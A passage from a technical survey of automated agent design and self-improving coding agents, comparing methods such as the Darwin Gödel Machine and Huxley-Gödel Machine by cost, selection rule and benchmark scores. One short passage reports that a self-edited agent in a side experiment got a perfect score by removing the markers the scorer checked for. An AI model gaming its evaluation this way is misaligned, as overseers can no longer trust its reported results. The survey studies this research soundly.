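A designed agent has to repay the search, and it also tends to cost more per question than a simple one because it makes more calls. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compare agents by their cost per correct answer. If the search costs C₀ and each question costs c, then n questions cost C₀ + n·c. An agent with accuracy a gets n·a of them right. A hand-made agent has no search cost, so the designed agent (d) catches up with the hand-made one (h) after

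n* = C₀ / (c_h · a_d/a_h − c_d)

questions. If the agent's cost per question rises by a larger factor than its accuracy, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself.

El and colleagues reran the ADAS method three times on its four original benchmarks, again with GPT-4o designing agents for GPT-3.5. A variant that showed the designer only the seven hand-made agents, and none of its own earlier work, broke even after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU but never on MGSM or GPQA. The original method, which shows the designer the whole archive, did not break even on any benchmark.

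It also produced worse agents. On held-out questions, the best agent from the full-archive method averaged 52.2%, compared with 55.9% when the designer ignored its earlier designs and 55.2% when it saw only the seven best agents so far. The best hand-made agent averaged 49.0%. Most of the difference between the full-archive method and the other two comes from MGSM, where scores varied by several points between runs, so the experiment is better evidence that reading the full archive doesn't help than that it does harm.

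One reply is that cost per correct answer is the wrong measure for some uses. It includes the money spent on wrong answers but not the harm they cause, so it fits tasks where somebody can easily check answers and try again. Where mistakes do serious harm, a gain like the one on DROP could justify a higher cost per correct answer.

Searches have also become cheaper. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), Cadet, Cheng and colleagues ran about 1,700 AFlow searches for roughly $4,454, or less than $3 each, using small models and only 20 puzzles per test. At $3, a search pays for itself after far fewer questions, if it finds an improvement. In a small pilot in *Agent-UCT* (2026), two searches both selected the workflow they had started with,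 which already answered 22 of 24 questions.

The other objection is that an agent could get the same gain by answering several times and taking a vote, with no search at all. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes this comparison, on the same six benchmarks as the AFlow paper and again with GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average score and the total cost of running the tests, without the search:

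| Method | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers with a vote | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow's workflow in one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow in one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

AFlow beat the vote on all six benchmarks, though by a point or less on HumanEval and GSM8K. The MATH result probably exaggerates its average lead, which falls from 5.8 points to 3.3 without that benchmark. The vote scored 37.7% on MATH, compared with 51.3% for a single plain call. Zhang and colleagues had measured 50.4% for voting on their own selection of MATH problems. Voting shouldn't lower the score that much, so something may have gone wrong in how the test combined the answers.

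The last two rows of the table concern whether a workflow needs several agents. In most workflows the "agents" are the same model with different prompts, so one model can play all the roles in a single conversation. That is cheaper if the provider doesn't charge again for text the model has already processed, which the cost estimates assume. The single model still follows the workflow that the search found, so its success doesn't show that searching is unnecessary. OneFlow, the paper's own method, subtracts running cost from the score during the search. It matched AFlow's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost, which suggests that AFlow's workflows are expensive partly because its search doesn't reward cheaper ones.

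A stricter test gives the workflow and a single agent the same amount of computation. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) did this with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and workflows generated by a language model. The single agent did better on questions about long documents (48.0% against 40.5%) and financial reports (38.0% against 33.0%). On harder versions of the tasks, the workflows gained about 39 points. The researchers conclude that a workflow is worthwhile only where a single agent fails, though they made the harder tasks with their own system for producing such failures.

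Cadet and colleagues found large gains on some hard puzzles with newer models. On a navigation puzzle, workflows of GPT-5.4 mini and nano averaged 89.1%, while one call to the full GPT-5.4 solved 10.0%. On magic squares, the workflows averaged 35.9% and the single call solved 3.3%. These puzzles are among the most favorable to the workflows. A workflow could also make up to 20 calls while GPT-5.4 made one, so extra attempts may account for some of the difference.

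Their other results suggest that extra attempts aren't the whole explanation. Workflows that began with several independent solvers and one step to combine their answers (much like repeated sampling) did worse than other workflows by a median of 4.5 points. Workflows whose calls took turns adding to a shared document did better by 13.5 points. Those with longer prompts did better by 11.8 points, so wording still matters after the search moves to code. These figures are correlations among the workflows AFlow tried, and the combining step was a model call rather than a vote. A comparison with voting on these puzzles at equal cost would be stronger evidence.

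### The designer doesn't learn

ADAS, AFlow and OneFlow all improve the task agent but not the designer. In ADAS, the designer produces the thirtieth agent with the same model, instructions and review steps as the first. Only the archive grows, and El and colleagues found that showing all of it to the designer didn't help. AFlow gives its designer better records, but the rule for choosing which workflow to edit and the instructions for editing it never change.

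The agents these searches produce can't take over the design work either. An agent that answers reading-comprehension questions well has no particular skill at writing agents, so a gain on DROP doesn't improve the next round of design. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so a search could in principle improve it too, and some later systems do make the designer editable. A coding agent can both solve tasks and design agents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper tests whether that helps by comparing its self-editing agent with a version whose designer stayed fixed.

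## Letting a coding agent edit its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, with no separate designer. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent that improves itself also gets better at making improvements, in which case its later changes should be better than its early ones. The team came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, but the experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025.

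### From a failure to a child

The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent. Its two tools are a shell and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. To change one line of a thousand-line file with this editor, the model has to write out all thousand lines. The agent's prompt gives the location of the repository, the problem to solve and instructions for running the tests, and leaves everything else to the model.

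In each iteration, the system first picks a parent from the archive and, usually, one search task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the failure. It reads the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the bug report, the agent's fix and the test results (including the hidden tests, which the agent never sees). Following its instructions, o1 proposes one improvement meant to help in any repository, not only with this bug, and writes it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request a user might file with a software project.

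The parent then works on that issue as it would on any other, except that the repository contains its own code, and the edited code becomes the child. The parent receives the proposal but not the failure that prompted it.

The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. A child that has broken its own tools can't solve tasks or produce children, so the system discards it. Every other child enters the archive, even if it scores well below its parent. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that passes the check attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to go on to a set of 50.

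These stages save a lot of money. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with the model used in the experiments, so testing each of a run's 80 children on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), a reanalysis of the public logs, lists three goals that the designers wrote by hand and that can replace a failed task as the starting point for an edit on SWE-bench. The goals are to stop submitting empty patches (a patch is the set of changes an agent submits), to cope with the randomness of the model's answers, and to avoid running out of context, the amount of text the model can take in. A parent that qualifies for all three gets one of them about 58% of the time and a failed task otherwise. On Polyglot, every edit starts from a failed task.

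Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that systems like DGM generally base each edit on one failed attempt and so ignore the comparisons that an archive makes possible. Their successor to DGM can also base an edit on several tasks at once, or on how an agent from another lineage handled the same task.

### What the agent can't change

The agent may rewrite its prompts, tools and control code, but not the code that runs the search. In the released *Darwin Gödel Machine* code, the first agent's main file is `coding_agent.py`. A separate search program, `DGM_outer.py`, picks the parents, runs the tests and determines which versions enter the archive.

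The instructions to o1 stay the same too, and they reflect a fair amount of the designers' experience. They include keeping tools general, avoiding loops with no fixed end, and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool, because the agent is already good at picking the right one. The weights of all the models are frozen.

Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who developed Hyperagents, argue that fixed, handcrafted mechanisms like this limit how fast a system can improve. Zhang and colleagues left the search fixed to save computation. A coding agent could in principle edit the search, which is also code, but properly testing one new selection rule would take at least one full search.

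The agents run in isolated environments with strict time limits because no person has reviewed their code. They are also not supposed to have access to the scoring code, but in a side experiment one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scorer checked for.

### How the system picks a parent

The selection rule favors versions that score well and have few children. For a version with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children, it computes

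s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))),  h = 1 / (1 + n),  weight = s · h

A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor, s, rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second factor, h, falls to a half after one working child and to a third after two. With three versions in the archive, the rule might give these chances:

| Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight | Chance |
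|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |

The version with the best score is not the most likely to be chosen. With no children, it would have had a 61% chance, but one child would have been enough to put it just behind the version that scores 40%. The weakest version still has a real chance of being chosen, so the search can return to it much later.

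A child counts towards n only if it can still edit code. A parent whose edits keep breaking the agent therefore retains its full weight, and the search may select it many times.

### Scores and cost

Each run lasted 80 iterations, with one child produced in each. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the self-edits. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks, mainly because it was faster to run. A rising Polyglot score therefore shows that the scaffold got better for o3-mini, which is only indirect evidence that Claude was getting better at editing it.

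| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (up to 200 tasks) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (full set) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the full set gives the better estimate because the search used the 50 tasks to pick the best agent. That agent's score of 38.0% on them probably includes some luck. If it again solved 19 of the 50, it must have solved about 29% of the other 175 tasks, still about twice the first agent's rate of about 14%. The SWE-bench result has no such check, and its 200 tasks come from only three Python projects, with about three quarters from the web framework Django.

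A score of 50.0% was close to those of the best open agents of the time. OpenHands, a hand-built agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. Anthropic had reported 49% on the full benchmark, also with that model, for an agent with only a shell and a well-designed editor. In two weeks, the search closed most of the gap between a deliberately weak scaffold and a good one, but it didn't surpass what engineers had already achieved. (The best models of 2026 solve about 95% of the full benchmark.) On Polyglot, however, the best agent outscored Aider, a hand-built agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for over a year.

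One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. Testing probably accounts for most of that, since about 40 of the 80 child agents worked, and testing them all on 60 tasks each would cost about $14,000 in total. Sixty Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $5. The price depends heavily on the base model, which explains why DGM cost so little in Ren and colleagues' comparison with ELITE.

### What the agent changed

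The best SWE-bench agent is the result of six edits to the first one:

1. The agent rejects its own patch if the patch is empty or changes only test files, and starts again, up to three times in all.
2. The editor can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. The editor replaces one exact piece of text with another, and refuses if the piece is missing or occurs more than once.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes everything but the last two messages and continues.
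5. The agent collects up to three usable patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose between them.
6. Later attempts can see the earlier patches and their test results, and the model chooses only between patches that tie for the best test score.

These are sensible changes that a programmer could have written in an afternoon each, but it is less clear how many of them the system invented. The new editor closely matches the one in Anthropic's hand-built agent, which also accepts a replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once and uses the same parameter names, `old_str` and `new_str`. The models may have rediscovered this design or remembered it from training. The designers had supplied the chooser in the fifth edit, since the first edit's unchanged lines already import it as a function called `score_tie_breaker`. The agent only had to connect it. Three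 of the features also fit the designers' goals closely. The first edit deals with empty patches, the fourth with running out of context, and the fifth with random variation between answers.

The Polyglot run is better evidence that the system can find such features from failures alone, because that run had no hand-written goals. Its best agent also makes up to three attempts, and each new attempt starts with an analysis of the earlier test results. The agent's editor can replace text, insert lines and undo a change. One of the agent's edits counted passed tests by how often "ok" appeared in the output, so a "not ok" line counted as both a pass and a failure. A later edit partly fixed this by reading the test output separately for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but kept the crude count as a fallback.

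How an agent implements an idea can matter as much as the idea. Two versions from the SWE-bench run both tried to let the editor change part of a file. One kept the old edit command, added options for different types of edit, and scored 23.3%. The other, which belongs to the winning lineage, replaced the command with the exact-text replacement above and scored 40.5%. The comparison is rough because 40.5% isn't a possible score on 60 tasks, so it must come from the larger test. Still, the 40.5% score suggests that the agent had made about two thirds of its total gain once it had the new editor.

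The winning lineage twice included a version that scored below its parent, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always built on the best version would have abandoned the lineage at those points. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes such weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs. They may have been, but the system scores each version only once, and He's analysis suggests that scores can vary by about three points without any real change in the agent. A small drop could therefore come from a good edit that got an unlucky score, and keeping the child is the right decision whether or not the drop is real.

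Several of these features also helped with other base models and on the other benchmark, and coding agents built by people now commonly have them. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an agent that solved 65.4% of the tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write fixes and o1 as an "ensembler" to choose among them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% with only a shell and a text-replacing editor. At least on this benchmark, the editor seems to have stayed useful longer than the retries and the chooser, perhaps because a stronger model more often gets the fix right the first time.

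### What each comparison isolates

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the design removed or replaced. The table shows the best score that each variant reached:

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed designer | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-designer variant tests the effect of self-editing. The first agent makes every edit, whichever version the search selects as the parent, while the archive and selection rule stay the same. ADAS uses this arrangement. The variant scored 11 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot.

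This comparison is weak because its fixed designer, the first agent, is a poor programmer. It has to rewrite whole files, and the files get longer as later versions add features. A self-editing agent soon gets a better editing tool, so the 11-point difference could come from self-editing itself or just from having decent tools. A fixed designer that was good from the start, such as OpenHands, would have been a much stronger baseline, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

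The variant that always builds on the best parent still edits its own code and differs only in how it selects parents. SICA, the other early agent that edits all of its own code, selects parents the same way. The variant scores 10 points lower on SWE-bench, which is the most direct evidence in the paper that it helps to build on weaker versions too.

The no-archive variant removes all selection by score as well as the ability to return to older versions. It always edits the newest version that still works, so a child replaces its parent even if it scores lower. Its score of 23.0%, barely above the starting score, mainly shows that repeated edits bring little improvement if the system accepts them whether or not they help.

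These numbers come from few runs. For each benchmark, the public logs contain one run of the full system, one with a fixed designer and one without an archive, and the paper reports only one score for the best-parent variant. Zhang and colleagues did repeat the full DGM on Polyglot, but not on SWE-bench. The three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the variants' 28.0% and 30.0% are unlikely to be due to chance, though nobody has measured how much the variants' own scores vary from run to run.

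The variants ran for the same number of iterations as the full system but cost less. A run with a fixed designer or without an archive cost about $10,000, compared with $22,000 for the full system, largely because fewer of their children worked well enough to need the longer tests. With the full system's budget, the fixed designer could have made roughly twice as many attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that its gains tapered off quickly, so the extra attempts might not have helped much.

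### Whether the edits get better

If self-editing makes an agent better at editing itself, later edits should improve the agent more than early ones. He's reanalysis found no sign of this on SWE-bench. On average, a child agent scored 1.1 points above its parent in the full system and 0.7 points below it with the fixed designer. The score changes had a standard deviation of about 7 points in both runs, so neither average is clearly different from zero. A typical edit in the full system fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six others. Better parents didn't produce better edits, and the average change got smaller over the generations.

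The share of edits that left the agent working did improve in the self-editing run, from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. With the fixed designer, it fell from 42% to 23%, and the drop was larger when the designer was editing a better version. Over the full runs, self-editing produced a working agent in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench and 75% on Polyglot, compared with 33% and 23% for the fixed designer.

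So the agent did get better at one part of changing itself, avoiding breakage. This is a case of the feedback that Zhang and colleagues were looking for, but it is limited, because a success rate that starts at 43% can grow by a factor of 2.3 at most.

The logs also raise doubts about the diagnosis step. Because DGM picks the failed task at random, He could check whether an edit was more likely to fix the task that prompted it than another task the parent had failed. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 points or more.

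The edits may still have been useful. An edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures will help with all of them equally, and o1 has instructions to propose such edits. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures in two repositories led o1 to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines. But if different failures lead to the same advice, o1 may be recommending what it already knows about good coding agents, and the failure log may add little.

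He also ran a small experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model read a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and then revised its own written instructions. The revision fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the model's other failures, so the feedback clearly did influence the edit. But the new instructions lowered the overall score by 19 points, mostly because the model got questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. An edit can evidently fix the failure it targets without improving the agent, which is some support for asking o1 for general proposals.

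Edits that do nothing on average could still take an agent from 20% to about 50%. He simulated runs in which the true effect of an edit averaged zero but varied as widely as in the logs, using DGM's own rules for choosing parents and the measured share of working children. The best agent in the median run reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. With the fixed designer's figures, the median was 44%, compared with 39% in the real run.

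The simulation takes its numbers from the same runs it tries to reproduce, so it shows that random edits and selection would be enough, not that nothing else was going on. It also shows how little one run can settle. Nine out of ten simulated runs of the full system ended between 37% and 65%, and nine out of ten with the fixed designer between 31% and 59%. With that much overlap, a second pair of SWE-bench runs could plausibly put the fixed designer ahead. (The three real runs on Polyglot varied a good deal less than this, so the simulation may exaggerate the role of luck.)

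If He's account is roughly right, the agent's role in DGM is to supply a steady stream of working variants, some of which happen to be much better than their parents. Most of the improvement then comes from the tests and the selection rule, which the agent isn't allowed to edit.

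## Choosing which version to build on, and how much to test it

Testing and selecting versions may account for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress and certainly account for most of its cost. Testing 80 versions on 60 tasks each would take 4,800 agent runs. Using fewer tasks saves money but makes the scores noisier. For a version that solves about half its tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 60 tasks and 16 with 10.

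Even an exact score wouldn't be enough to choose which version to build on, because it measures how well a version fixes bugs, not how well its descendants will. A version can score highly because of a trick that doesn't help later versions improve, and another can score poorly just after gaining a tool that makes later edits easier.

### Building on the best version

SICA uses the simplest rule. As Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe it, the best version so far reads the archive of earlier versions and results, picks an improvement and makes it. The new version then attempts all the search tasks. "Best" depends on cost and speed as well as accuracy:

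U = 0.5 · p + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Here p is the score on a task, between 0 and 1. SICA stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility. Under these weights, gaining ten percentage points of accuracy raises utility as much as saving $2 or 60 seconds per task.

A run of 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about $7,000. The agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified started at 17%, reached 47% at iteration 9, was down to 27% at iteration 13, and peaked at 53% at iteration 14. Iteration 13 was probably a bad edit, but it did no lasting harm because the next edit started from the best version instead of the newest.

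The starting score of 17% is low partly because of the five-minute time limit. Robeyns and colleagues explain that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower costs, so some of the improvement was from finishing in time. They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so poor first suggestions, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to be followed by variations on them. Always building on the highest-scoring version does little to prevent this, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored about 10 points lower when its designers made it choose parents that way.

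### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, propose judging a version by what grows out of it. They borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of a version a is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

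CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), for a′ in the final clade of a ]

U is an agent's true success rate. Nobody can calculate this value during the search because it depends on edits that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

The estimate is an average, but the definition refers to the best descendant. HGM narrows the difference by running more tests on versions that do well, so their results count for more in the average.

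Suppose two versions have each attempted 20 tasks, and so have their children:

| Version | Own results | Children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |
| B | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 24 of 40 (60.0%) |

B has the better clade, although A itself scored higher. Forty tests are too few to be sure that B's clade is better, so HGM adds some randomness through Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random number from Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), a distribution of the success rates that are plausible given the results. The version with the highest draw becomes the parent. A's draws center on 52% and B's on 60%, both with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so B beats A about three times in four. An untested version draws evenly from 0 to 1 and would beat B about 40% of the time.

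HGM also multiplies both numbers in the distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget, which makes the draws less random as the budget runs out. Given the same results as above, B would beat A 83% of the time with half the budget left, and 98% of the time with a tenth left.

The systems also differ in how much they test each version. DGM and SICA test each new version on a batch of tasks straight away. HGM instead decides at every step whether to create a new version or run an existing one on a single further task. It creates a version whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of versions, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 versions, with fewer than 15 tests each on average. HGM picks the version to test with a second round of Thompson sampling, this time on each version's own results, so a version that fails its first nine tasks gets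 few further tests.

The name refers to a theorem in the paper. A search with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that proofs use no resources, every edit uses the same amount and only the final agent's score matters. Under those assumptions, the machine only chooses between a parent and its child, and CMP is exactly the expected final result of each choice. The theorem doesn't cover the estimate of CMP that HGM uses.

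To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the best score that a version's descendants later reached, leaving out the version itself and the branch with the best descendant. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for scores in SICA's search and 0.29 for scores in DGM's. But those figures give more weight to versions with more tests. With equal weights the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so the advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot the advantage is large with either weighting.

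Each method then had a budget of 800 tests, starting from the same agent:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests because its queries had outgrown the model's context window. HGM seems to find agents about as good as DGM's in much less time. It beat DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench and was faster, but it also runs edits and tests in parallel on every free processor, so its selection rule doesn't account for all the time saved. Ren and colleagues later ran both systems three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. HGM averaged 88.3% and DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task, but HGM took 16 hours and DGM 43.

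A larger HGM run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests. It raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent using that model on the leaderboard at the time.

### Learning more from the same tests

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's selection rule but can base its edits on comparisons between tasks and between lineages. Liu and colleagues also steer the tests towards tasks that some version has already failed. Different lineages then attempt the same tasks more often, so their results can be compared without running extra tests.

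With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests, this raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for HGM. On a Polyglot subset of about the same size, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for HGM. The Polyglot gap is about nine tasks, which is hard to explain by luck alone. But when Liu and colleagues removed only the comparisons between lineages, the Polyglot score was 74.6%, lower than HGM's, even though that variant could still compare tasks and HGM can't. Single runs of these searches evidently vary by several points.

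*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system that picks a group of parents instead of one. The parents pool their code changes and test results, and each edits its own code after reading the whole pool. A group of K parents produces K children, and a useful discovery can spread to several lineages at once.

### Judging an edit before testing it

Having a language model read a version's code costs much less than testing that version. SIFT, the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), uses a judge model to compare the complete code of a new version with that of up to ten of the strongest existing versions. The judge compares two versions at a time and picks the better one, without seeing the tasks or the results. Ten comparisons using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost about $0.44, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

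The judge's verdicts can contradict one another, so SIFT combines them with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Each version i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that the judge prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts together, so a win against a strong version counts for more than a win against a weak one. It then chooses parents with probability

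P(i) ∝ exp(−α · judge rank − β · accuracy rank − η · log(1 + v))

where v is how often version i has already been a parent. A version that is still waiting for its tests borrows its own parent's accuracy, so the search can build on it without waiting.

On the full Polyglot set with o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as judge and 29.8% without a judge. Three more runs with the judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the single run without one. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge, SIFT scored 31.6%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a strong model's knowledge of what makes a good agent.

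The Terminal-Bench experiment shows that a small test can be misleading. The version with the best score in the search had solved 19 of 50 tasks, but it averaged 28.1% over three runs of the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The version the judge preferred had solved only 18 of the 50 but averaged 36.7%. The judge had noticed from the code that the top-scoring version's main new feature, a self-checking step, was off by default, and that its rewritten shell tool started afresh with every command, although it was described as remembering earlier ones. A search without a judge also selected a version that had solved 19 of 50, and that version did no better than the starting agent.

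On Polyglot, the judge's ranking correlated better with the real scores when it read complete code (0.68) than when it read only the changes (0.40).

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) replaces the judge with a simple formula. The formula predicts the child's score as a weighted sum of the parent's score and eight numbers computed from the text of the proposed edit. The system learns the weights from 96 trial edits at the start of each run. After that, the model proposes eight edits at a time, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

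The results below are averages of 12 runs on held-out tasks, and every search method used the same number of tests. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests.

| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Parent's score only | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
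| HGM's selection rule | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Predicted score | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, prediction beat the parent's score by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0). Its 1.9-point lead over HGM's rule could be chance. The predictions correlate only weakly with the measured scores (0.18 to 0.34), but even weak predictions help when they can be made for eight candidates without running more tests. Learning the weights, however, took 96 trial edits, which used about 70% of each run's tests, so the method mainly moves the testing to the start of the search.

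### Searching without task scores

Two systems from 2026 use no task scores. ELITE, by Ren and colleagues, merges edits instead of choosing between them. In each round, the model reads the current agent's code, lists seven weaknesses and fixes each one in a separate copy of this parent. It then reads the copies and identifies which changes can work together, which duplicate or contradict one another, and which are unfinished or needlessly complicated. It applies the compatible changes to the original parent to produce a single child.

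Rewriting the changes also gives the model a chance to correct them. In one case, a copy had a parser that could recover badly formatted commands but failed if the command contained a brace inside single quotes. The merged version handled both single and double quotes.

Scripts check that each copy compiles, has the functions the system needs and changes only permitted files. The merged child must also pass short tests of its tool calls and main loop, or the system keeps the parent. None of these checks measures whether the agent has become better at fixing bugs.

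Ren and colleagues compared the three systems on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, each starting from the same agent:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hours | Cost | Qwen-3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | – | – | 33.3% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 43.2 | $45 | 50.0% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 15.7 | $30 | 48.3% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 4.9 | $8 | 45.6% |

With DeepSeek, ELITE's three-run average came within two tasks of HGM's and one of DGM's. The comparison favors the other two, because they used these 60 tasks to select their versions and ELITE's search did not. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, warn that reusing tasks in this way can make adaptation to the test look like general progress. On two benchmarks that no system had used during its search, ELITE's agents scored higher than the others. With Qwen, ELITE was up to three tasks behind, though DGM and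 HGM ran only once each.

Without the validity checks, three runs averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, no better than the starting agent. ELITE keeps only one lineage, so a broken child becomes the parent of everything that follows and has to repair itself with broken tools. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the checks on the separate copies rejected seven of 48, six of them wrongly. The stricter checks on merged children, which may well have been the ones that mattered, rejected two of seven, one for using tools in the wrong order and one for exceeding a limit on calls.

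*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives the agent a different kind of evidence, the records of its earlier attempts to modify itself. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final code changes. If an edit failed because the agent had misremembered a line of code, the next version can add a tool or a habit that prevents this. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations. One has instructions to look for missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing course when something fails. Both can read the latest records from either lineage.

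The gains are smaller than ELITE's and less consistent. With DeepSeek models, both final agents solved 86.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 81.7%. With GPT-5.6 models, one rose from 75.0% to 77.5% and the other didn't improve. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same two GPT agents rose from 43.8% to 55.1% and 44.9%. The search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with GPT. It did about as well as two searches guided by scores, which cost up to twice as much. But those searches chose between versions using only ten tasks, so the comparison shows that searching without scores can work as well as searching with very noisy ones.

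Whether the records help is less certain. With DeepSeek, the average of the two lineages fell from 86.7% to 83.8% when the agent couldn't read the records, and by the same amount when the starting agent made all the edits. Each drop is about three or four tasks out of 120, and each variant was run only once. In the GPT run, the first changes included exact-text replacement and viewing a range of lines, the same editor features that DGM's winning lineage acquired in a search that cost $22,000. From the seventh generation on, most changes were better tools for reading the records, which probably help little with fixing other people's bugs.

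### How much selection by benchmark contributes

Ren and colleagues also replaced ELITE's merging step with several ways of choosing a single child. These are the scores on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks with DeepSeek, from one run each except for ELITE itself:

| How each round produces the next version | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% |
| One edit, with no choice | 81.7% |
| Seven edits, a model picks one | 83.3% |
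| Seven edits, SIFT-style judging picks one | 85.0% |
| Seven edits, merged (ELITE) | 85.6% |
| Seven edits, test scores pick one | 91.7% |

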